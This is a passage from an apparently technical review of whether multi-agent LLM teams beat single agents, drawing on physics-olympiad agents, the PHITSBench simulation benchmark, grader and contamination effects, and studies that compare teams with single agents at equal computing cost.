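*P1-VL* shows how the benefit of the same agents changes with a better base model. Reinforcement learning on about 8,000 physics problems, most of them with figures, raised Qwen3-VL's average on the 13 HiPhO papers from 33.9 marks to 39.3. The resulting model, P1-VL, scored higher alone than its text-only predecessor, P1, did with PhysicsMinions (38.4). Adding PhysicsMinions to P1-VL raised its average to 40.9.

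Training added 5.4 marks and the agents added 1.6. The agents might have added a different amount to Qwen3-VL before training, but the team does not report this. P1-VL with the agents scored below Gemini 3 Pro alone, which averaged 42.7, and just above GPT-5.2 alone, which averaged 40.6.

With the agents, P1-VL's score rose on 11 of the 13 papers and fell slightly on the other two. It won 12 golds and a silver both with and without them. The average is in raw marks, so the four PanPhO and PanMechanics papers, which carry 98 or 100 marks each, make up more than half of it. They also accounted for about two-thirds of the gain from using the agents.

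The table compares the two sets of PhysicsMinions results on the seven 2025 papers. Each score is the average percentage of full marks across the seven papers, with every paper counting equally. The last column divides the gain by the marks the model missed when working alone, because a strong model has less room to improve.

| Base model | Alone | With PhysicsMinions | Missing marks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
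| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33% | 42% | 14% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 47% | 65% | 33% |
| Intern-S1 | 55% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 75% | 31% |
| P1-VL | 71% | 74% | 12% |

The agents recovered the smallest share for the weakest and the strongest models. A plausible explanation is that a weak model audits poorly, while a strong one has already corrected the errors that a copy of itself would notice. Five models are too few to establish this, and P1-VL differs from the others in training as well as ability, because it was trained mainly on the kind of problem in the test. Still, the results in the table are a reason to doubt that a gain measured on one model will hold for its successor.

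The agents helped P1-VL a little more on FrontierScience-Olympiad, raising its total score from 64.3% to 67.1%. The benchmark has 100 text-only questions in three sciences, so the gain can't come from reading figures better. Chemistry improved the most, from 71.3% to 77.2%, and physics rose from 65.5% to 67.3%. Biology fell from 30.0% to 26.3%, but it has only ten questions. If the team ran each one eight times, as it did on HiPhO, the drop is three answers out of 80.

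### Writing simulations that run

Much scientific work consists of producing something that has to function, rather than short answers like those to exam questions. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could write input files for PHITS, a program that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter. An input file describes the particle source, the materials, the geometry, and the quantities to record, called tallies.

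GPT-5.4 could already edit existing files well, so the useful comparison is on 86 tasks that required a complete file from a written description. The software ran each file and gave it a score of

0.5E + 0.5F,

where E is 1 if the simulation ran without errors and produced the expected output, and F measures from 0 to 1 how well the results agreed with a reference simulation. F is zero if the file didn't run. A task counted as solved at 0.95 or above, so the file had to run and have an F of at least 0.90. No language model took part in the marking.

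Ji and Boriskina built a team of three agents. A Composer writes the file, and a Manager runs it, checks the output and decides whether to order repairs. A Repairer makes the changes, up to five times. They compared the team with single calls and with Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding agent, which could also run PHITS and revise its work. The catalogue in the table is a guide to PHITS's rules that they compiled for language models, largely from the program's source code.

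| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 86 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference material | 0 | $0.01 |
| One call with the manual | 28 | $0.18 |
| One call with the manual and catalogue | 49 | $0.20 |
| Manager-based team | 57 | $0.13 |
| General coding agent | 63 | $0.82 |

Reference material made by far the largest difference. The team and the coding agent had the same material as the best single call, so the team's 8 extra solutions and the coding agent's 14 came mainly from running the simulation and repairing the file. This didn't require three separate roles, since the coding agent did it without them.

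The coding agent's lead over the team is uncertain. Each result comes from one run, and the lead of six tasks out of 86 is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples. The coding agent also had no limit on repairs and used the highest reasoning setting throughout, while only the Repairer in the team used that setting. The higher setting raised the number of tasks solved on single calls only from 49 to 52, but it may matter more in a long series of repairs.

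The team's clearest advantage is its price. It cost less than even the single call with the same material, because it looked up passages as needed instead of sending the whole manual each time. Each additional task the coding agent solved cost about $10, which could still be cheap compared with an engineer's time.

The team failed four tasks that the best single call had solved. Ji and Boriskina traced these failures to the Repairer, which had changed correct parts of a file while dealing with an unrelated warning. Given the total scores, the team must also have solved 12 tasks that the single call had not. Treated as a revision of the single call's answers, the team's work fixed 12 of 37 wrong answers (32%) and spoiled 4 of 49 right ones (8%). That is well above the break-even point described earlier, although stricter limits on what the Repairer may change could have prevented some of the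 four failures.

In 25 of the team's 29 failures, the simulation ran without a fault but gave the wrong physical result, so running it was not enough to catch the error. A badly configured tally was the main cause in 19 cases. For example, one description specified a particle current per unit of energy, but the team chose a setting that left out the division by energy. The Manager had a tool for comparing the tallies with the request, but it evidently missed many such mistakes.

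Ji and Boriskina took the tasks from PHITS's official example library, which they also consulted when refining the catalogue. The catalogue may therefore suit these tasks unusually well, which could inflate the rise from 28 to 49. This should matter less when comparing the single call, the team and the coding agent, because all three had the catalogue.

In a small check outside the benchmark, the coding agent set up four standard problems, such as finding how deep a proton beam penetrates water. Three results agreed closely with reference data. The fourth, for gamma rays passing through lead, gave an attenuation 14% too low because the chosen tally also counted scattered rays. The team of agents was not tested on these problems.

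### Faults in the marking

Most of the olympiad comparisons rely on a language model to mark the answers. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-32B mark the same kinds of answers to physics problems, using the same instructions. Qwen3-32B gave higher scores in every case, by up to 37 percentage points. The difference was larger for some of the models being tested than for others, so changing the grader could also reverse their order.

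Comparing a model with an improved version of itself was safer. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems. The table shows its gain in percentage points over the version without this training, according to each grader. PhysOlym-A is a set of 500 olympiad problems that Yang compiled.

| Test | Gain marked by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gain marked by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 8.3 | 2.8 |
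| PhysUniBench, open questions | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| PhysOlym-A | 17.6 | 13.2 |

The trained model scored higher every time, but its lead varied widely. Part of the change on OlympiadBench may have arisen because Yang had to generate the trained model's answers again for the second grader. If scores for agent systems follow the same pattern, we can be fairly confident that PhysicsMinions improved Intern-S1's results, but much less confident that the improvement on the International paper was 4.9 marks rather than 3 or 7.

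Grading also requires a usable reference answer. Claude could not judge the responses to 13.9% of the PhysOlym-A problems because their official solutions were marking schemes or depended on a figure.

### Leaked and altered problems

A model that has seen a test problem during training may remember the answer instead of working it out. Developers usually check for this by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. Yang's audit compared five-word sequences in three public collections of training problems with those in six physics tests and found no matches. It then added two further steps.

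1. A program converted each problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flagged pairs whose lists were similar. This can find problems that someone has reworded.
2. A language model read each flagged pair and decided whether it was the same problem or only the same topic.

In SciInstruct, a training collection of about 42,000 problems, the program flagged 4,846 pairs, and the language model confirmed 134 of them as near-duplicates. Fifteen of these matched problems in the physics part of OlympiadBench. The exact number depends on how similar problems must be to get flagged, and Yang checked only some of the language model's decisions.

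Fifteen problems out of 692 could change a model's OlympiadBench physics score by about two points at most, which is too little to explain MAPS's lead over GPT-4o. Both sides of that comparison also used the same model. But the audit covers only public collections, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google can search the data behind GPT-4o or Gemini, so the amount of leakage in most of these comparisons is unknown. Recent exams reduce the risk of leakage. For example, P1-VL's additional training used olympiad problems only up to 2023, while HiPhO's exam papers date from 2024 and 2025.

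Translation can change a score too. Yang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 59 olympiad problems in the original Estonian and in the organisers' English translation. It solved 18 in Estonian and 8 in English. Thirteen problems were solved only in Estonian and three only in English, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Yang concludes that translation makes problems harder by altering their wording and notation. Claude may instead have seen some of the Estonian originals and their solutions during training, in which case the English score would be the better measure of its ability.

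## Comparisons at equal computing cost

When a team of agents outperforms a single call to its base model, the reason may be the division of work or only the extra computing, which would also have helped the single model.

### Splitting the gain in two

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two effects with an identity. Let p_team be the team's accuracy and p_one the accuracy of a single call. Let f be the best accuracy the same model could reach on the team's budget without any exchange between separate lines of work. Then

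p_team − p_one = (p_team − f) + (f − p_one).

The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra computing. The single-model methods that count towards f include voting over independent samples, one long chain of reasoning, and a model revising its own draft.

The identity is true whatever f is, because f cancels. Estimating f is difficult because nobody can try every single-model method. Any baseline that researchers measure on the team's budget can at best match f, so comparing a team with that baseline gives an upper limit on the effect of coordination.

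*PACE* makes this comparison for 14 pairs of model and benchmark from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). One call averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a simple vote over five answers averaged 74.7%. The vote used the answers the debaters gave before they read each other's, so it used less computing than the debate. The debate's gain of 4.5 points over one call therefore combines a gain of almost 8 points from extra computing with a loss of about 3 from the discussion.

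### Counting the cost in samples

How many samples should the single model get? For a debate, *PACE* counts tokens. Suppose one sample has a prompt of 200 tokens and a completion of 800. K agents that each answer in T rounds cost as much as KT samples. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of the K − 1 others, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1) readings of a completion. If r is the completion's share of a sample's tokens (0.8 here), the debate costs as much as

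KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

samples. Three agents debating for two rounds make six calls, but they use as many tokens as 6 + 6 × 0.8 = 10.8 samples. If every agent rereads the whole discussion, including its own answers, the cost is 13.2 samples and grows with the square of the number of rounds.

The table shows the same accounting for PhysicsMinions, a system with auditors, assuming a bug report is a quarter as long as a solution.

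| Call | Reads | Writes | Cost in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Problem | Solution | 1.0 |
| Introspector, improving | Problem, solution | Solution | 1.8 |
| Introspector, repairing | Problem, solution, bug report | Solution | 2.0 |
| Either auditor | Problem, solution | Bug report | 1.2 |

A solution that passes at once takes one Solver call and two cycles of improvement and auditing, which together use as many tokens as 1 + 2 × (1.8 + 1.2 + 1.2) = 9.4 samples. If the general auditor rejects the solution in all five cycles, the 23 calls use as many tokens as 34 samples. These figures leave out the perception stage, the auditors' long instructions and any hidden reasoning, so the true totals are probably higher. The best-of-3 baseline in the PhysicsMinions experiments used less than a third of the tokens that the quickest run needs.

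For free-form answers such as proofs, which can't be put to a vote, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different baseline, in which the model writes several independent solutions and one further call reads them all and selects or combines them. On the same assumptions, four solutions and a combining call use as much computing as 8.2 samples, which is no more than a PhysicsMinions run that passes at once uses.

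*PACE* lists six resources on which two systems can be matched: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to tools or checkers. Two systems can rarely be equal on all six, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results.

### Which comparisons prove what

Budgets don't have to be exactly equal for a comparison to be informative. What matters is which side had more.

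| Single model's budget | Team scores higher | Team scores the same or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the team's | Undecided: computing may explain the lead | Coordination brought no gain |
| Equal | The team beats this baseline | Coordination brought no gain |
| Larger than the team's | The team beats this baseline | Undecided: computing may explain the deficit |

A team that wins at equal computing cost has beaten only the baseline tested, and another single-model method might have done better. The olympiad comparisons of PhysicsMinions and MAPS with their base models belong in the top row, and the teams scored higher, so the question remains undecided.

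Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this rule to re-examine 516 team configurations from nine published studies. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that voted over samples or had a matched budget. Teams had a lower average score in all eight studies with such baselines, and scored 2.0 points higher on average in the ninth, which compared methods with roughly similar amounts of computing. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single call, the team no longer led when the single model's answer was chosen by voting over samples.

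The 4.2-point deficit is a poor guide to how a well-designed team would perform. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of multi-agent systems, and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. Leaving that study out reduces the deficit to 2.9 points. Only two studies matched a named resource, and in those the deficit was 1.2 points. The teams in the audit also averaged 3.2 points below a single call, which used far less computing, so many of them must have been badly designed.

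*PACE* adds an experiment with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Five agents debating for three rounds answered 56.7% correctly, about 1.5 points below the estimated accuracy of voting with the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points below to 3.5 points above. The debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

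In a control condition to test whether the content of the messages mattered, each agent received messages of the same length from debates about other questions. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with the real messages.

### Equal thinking tokens

The most direct argument for a single agent comes from information theory. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team passes on. The agents produce M from C, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality,

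I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. An ideal reader of C could write the team's messages for itself and then do whatever the team does with them. It would therefore make no more errors than the team.

The argument assumes that a model makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. The same inequality applies to a chain of thought, which a model also produces from the question. A chain of thought adds no information about the answer in this sense, yet it more than doubled the scores of large models on GSM8K. So the theorem shows that messages can't add information, but not whether writing and reading them helps a real model think. It also doesn't cover a search or measurement that brings in new information.

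Tran and Kiela therefore tested four models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They gave a single agent and each of five team designs the same cap on total thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and four of the teams. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps for a chain of workers. In the parallel-roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work on the full question. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

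| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

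With a cap of 100 thinking tokens, the single agent can't write any useful reasoning. Several of the teams did better at that cap, perhaps because their messages don't count toward it. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over the best team shrank from 3.0 points at a cap of 1,000 to 0.3 at 10,000. The result at 10,000 is closer to a tie than to the win claimed in the paper's title.

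The sequential team stayed about 4 points behind the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that it isn't really a team, because it is one line of reasoning cut into pieces. Leaving it out changes the average difference between teams and the single agent, including the 100-token results, from −0.7 points to +0.2.

The case for the single agent is stronger because it often used far fewer tokens than the cap allowed. With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 217 to 286 when working alone, depending on which system got the question right, and roughly twice as many in the sequential team. The single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the team got wrong, compared with 72 the other way round. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent missed,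 but more often it led the team away from the question.

Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when the single agent can't use its context well, by replacing part of the text with mask symbols or random words. The single agent did better when 30% of the text was replaced, but the sequential team did better at 70%. The team never outperformed the single agent when they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

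### Equal numbers of calls

In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested a team much closer to a manager, worker and auditor. A planner sets sub-goals, an executor chooses each action, and a critic comments when the executor gets stuck. All three run on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic search improved their instructions, using no more model calls than the search for a single agent's instructions had used.

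On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, the single agent succeeded 75.4% of the time and the team 76.9%, a difference of two tasks (p = 0.80). On only 16 tasks did one system succeed and the other fail, which gives a 95% interval of about −4 to +7 percentage points for the team's advantage. On a simulated shopping site, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that could also be due to chance.

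The budgets were equal only during the search. On the test tasks, the team made 32.2 calls per task, 1.8 times the single agent's 18.0, and still had no clear lead. But the team's search budget had to cover three sets of instructions instead of one, and the search found no useful instructions for the planner or the critic. Dylan and colleagues also gave the team as many practice runs as the single agent, regardless of calls, and both scored 73.9%. The experiment is good evidence that adding a planner and a critic to a small model doesn't automatically help. A larger model might give better advice in those roles.

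### Comparable running time

The strongest result in favour of teams comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions in many configurations and estimated each one's running time from the number of arithmetic operations and the time needed to move the model's weights through memory. One method was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer the question, several copies in the next layer read all those answers and write better ones, and a single copy writes the final answer.

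| Method | Best accuracy within about 20 times the cost of one call |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency (10 samples) | 68.7% |
| Debate (4 agents, 2 rounds) | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents (5 models, 4 layers) | 71.4% |

With comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. Self-consistency had stopped improving at around ten samples, so more samples would not have closed the gap. Self-refinement scored lower than a single chain of thought at every setting, although it used more compute.

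The gains are small for a test of this size. A score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, though comparing methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise. Debate and mixture-of-agents also have more chances to produce a high score by luck, because they have two settings to vary while self-consistency has one.

*PACE* found the opposite on the same benchmark, where mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting at an equal number of tokens. The two experiments measured cost differently, but the size of the model may matter more. Mixture-of-agents needs a model to read several conflicting answers and recognise the best reasoning. This may produce less accurate answers than voting with an 8-billion-parameter model, but more accurate ones with a 70-billion-parameter model.

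### A central manager on six kinds of work

None of these experiments varied the type of work much. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four team arrangements on six benchmarks that require tools. They used up to nine models on each benchmark and tested 260 configurations in total. The table shows the average success rates of the single agent and of a team with a central manager.

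| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Central manager | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
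| PlanCraft | Sequential planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The planning tasks show how splitting work among agents can do harm. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The manager assigned the recipe research to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third job needed doing. The other two used up the budget and produced messages for the manager to read.

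Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. They can work independently until the manager combines their results. A single agent reading the same sources in sequence tended to run out of steps before examining any of them in depth.

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal, and they did match the maximum number of steps, but their measurements suggest that the centrally managed team used more computation than the single agent. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the team took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. The team had less than a third as many successes per token but almost the same overall success rate (46.3% against 46.6%), so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Its losses are therefore strong evidence against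 it. Its gain on financial analysis is much too large to ignore, but it doesn't prove that the team would beat a single agent given three times as many tokens.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), refers to this finding. It is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer errors to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

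The 45% figure is uncertain. It comes from a regression formula fitted to all 260 configurations, in which adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040) that shrinks as the single agent's score rises (−0.236). Dividing one coefficient by the other gives the single-agent score at which the two effects cancel. But the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so that score could be well above or below 45%.

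The second effect also becomes uncertain once the analysis accounts for the configurations coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust result and cite the coefficient for the single agent's score as support. But that coefficient is positive, which means that every kind of system does better on tasks where a single agent does well, and this is a different claim from saturation.

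The rule fits some benchmarks better than others. On the two coding benchmarks, it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. But the central manager made results worse on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored only 34.4%, and debate improved results by 5.6% on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 62.9%. Part of the pattern may also be due to chance. The coding benchmarks used 20 tasks each, and when a single agent scores high partly by luck, a team will tend to look worse by comparison.

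The full formula explains 37% of the variation in success between configurations that it wasn't fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Measures meant to capture how coordination works, such as message density and redundancy, add almost nothing. The formula is better at ranking arrangements, and correctly identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. It can't reliably predict success rates on a new kind of task.

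Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently and 4.4-fold under a central manager. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be increases in the task failure rate, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and centrally managed teams failed 53.7%, almost the same as the single agent. The manager may well catch errors that independent agents let through, but it changes the final result far less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

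### When both sides have a proof checker

Scientific systems often rely on an outside check, and a fair comparison must give the single agent the same check. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that come with a proof of correctness. The single, sequential agent writes the program and its proof, submits both to the proof checker Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. In the team version, software splits the proof into separate goals and sends each to its own agent. An agent that finds its goal unprovable can request a change to the program, and the software keeps any finished proofs that still apply.

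| Base model | Sequential agents | Team with separate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The sequential score counts a task as solved if any of 16 independent attempts succeeds, which is valid here because Lean identifies the successful attempt. Each attempt had up to 32 turns, for a maximum of 512, while the team could use up to 128 agents with 8 turns each, for a maximum of 1,024. The team lost with three of the four models despite having twice the turn limit, and its small win with Gemini could come from the extra turns.

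Splitting the work may still help on larger programs. Gloeckle and colleagues saw the team of agents make steady progress on sorting algorithms over hundreds of calls, because it kept the finished parts of a proof when another part failed. They describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### How close the tests come to scientific problems

| Test | Figures | Tools | Auditing | What the researchers tried to equalise |
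|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | No | No | In some teams | Thinking tokens |
| Dylan and colleagues | No | Actions in a simulator | A critic | Calls while searching for instructions |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | No | No | Only self-criticism | Estimated running time |
| Kim and colleagues | No | 2 to 16 tools | A manager that cross-checks | Maximum steps |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | No | Lean and an automatic solver | A proof checker on both sides | No exact match |

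No test in the table uses figures, so these results can't show whether a perception module justifies the extra computation, although extracting text from images produced some of the largest gains on physics problems. The questions in the first and third rows resemble the text-only part of an exam. The study by Kim and colleagues is the closest to laboratory or data work, where an agent has to choose among many tools. The study by Gloeckle and colleagues is the closest to a system whose auditor has real evidence, but most physics problems have no equivalent of the Lean proof checker.

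### Conditions under which a team could win

If every agent sees the same evidence and runs on the same model, messages can't add information, so the team can outperform a vote or a longer chain of thought only by using its tokens better. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) analyze how hard that is for agents that vote on a yes-or-no question in small groups. Each group passes its majority verdict up to another group, and so on to the top.

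For groups of three, the calculation is short. Call the amount by which an agent beats chance its signal. If the signals are weak and the errors independent, a majority of three has 1.5 times the signal of one agent. If all three agents share the same error or the same success a fraction ρ of the time, the factor is 1.5 − 0.5ρ. If a message preserves only a fraction γ of the signal, the factor becomes

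α = γ(1.5 − 0.5ρ).

With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, α is exactly 1, and adding more layers of agents does not help. If α is below 1, each layer weakens the signal until the final verdict is no better than a guess.

Even when α is above 1, the team has to split its computing budget. With N agents, the signal grows as Nˢ, where s = log α / log 3. But each agent gets only 1/N of the computing, which reduces its own signal by a factor of N^β, where β measures how quickly one agent improves with more computing. The team outperforms a single agent with the same budget only if s > β. Independent errors and perfect messages give s = 0.37, and this falls to 0.20 when agents share half their errors. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that share its assumptions, so it is best used to identify what to measure. The theory also covers only voting, and dividing up the work can help in other ways.

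Communication can add information when each agent holds something the others lack. *PACE* tested this with a task in which facts known to all five agents favoured a wrong option and facts divided among them favoured the right one. Debate produced the right answer 18.2% of the time, and a vote among 30 samples, each given part of the evidence, 1.0%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, and a single call given all the evidence scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. The agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of problems. When the evidence fits into one prompt, as it does for an exam question, putting it all there works far better than dividing it among agents. Separate agents make more sense when there is too much evidence to combine or when restrictions prevent combining it.

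An agent that uses tools rereads its record at every step, so each step of a long task processes more text than the last. If each of 30 steps adds 1,000 tokens, a single agent rereads 435,000 tokens in all. Three agents working in parallel for ten steps each reread 135,000 in total, which leaves 300,000 for a manager, and they still finish sooner. The saving is smaller where providers charge less for text the model has already processed, and it disappears if the agents need each other's records. Financial research can be divided this way, but a derivation in which each line depends on the last cannot.

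A team can also outperform a single agent when that agent can no longer make good use of everything in its context, as happened when Tran and Kiela corrupted most of the text. Liu and colleagues' theory similarly finds that reporting directly to one manager loses the least information as long as the manager can read every report, and that intermediate layers are useful only when the reports no longer fit. Olympiad problems, which are a few pages long, rarely come near this limit, but a repository of 400,000 datasets does.

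When an auditor checks an answer against evidence that the solver did not use, such as a simulation or the original figure, the gain comes from that evidence, not from having a separate agent. A single agent with access to the same simulation may do equally well, as the general coding agent did in PHITSBench, though it cost more there. Similarly, an auditor from another model family makes different mistakes from the solver, but a vote among models from both families could use that difference without a manager.

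### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive test would use one base model and several hundred problems with figures, all published after the model's training ended. Every system would have the same images, tools and reference material. The systems to compare are

- the full team, with its manager, perception module, solvers and auditors;
- one agent that keeps everything in a single context and may reason, use tools and revise until it reaches the team's average cost;
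- independent solutions from the same model, with one further call to select or combine them, at the same cost;
- the full team with each bug report replaced by one of equal length from a different problem.

The last system would show whether the auditors' findings help or the solver just benefits from another attempt. Running the other three at several budgets would show whether any advantage the team has lasts when the single agent also gets a larger budget. The researchers would need to record the input tokens, output tokens, cost and time of every call, including those in failed runs. Graders should see only final answers, or solutions rewritten in a common format, so that a team doesn't earn marks for writing out more steps.

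The number of problems matters as much as the design of the comparison. If only one of two systems is correct on 20% of problems, detecting a true difference of five percentage points with 80% probability takes about 630 problems. The theory paper of an International Physics Olympiad has three problems, each with several parts that depend on one another. Running a system on the same paper many times measures its average on that paper more precisely, but gives little information about how it would do on another paper.
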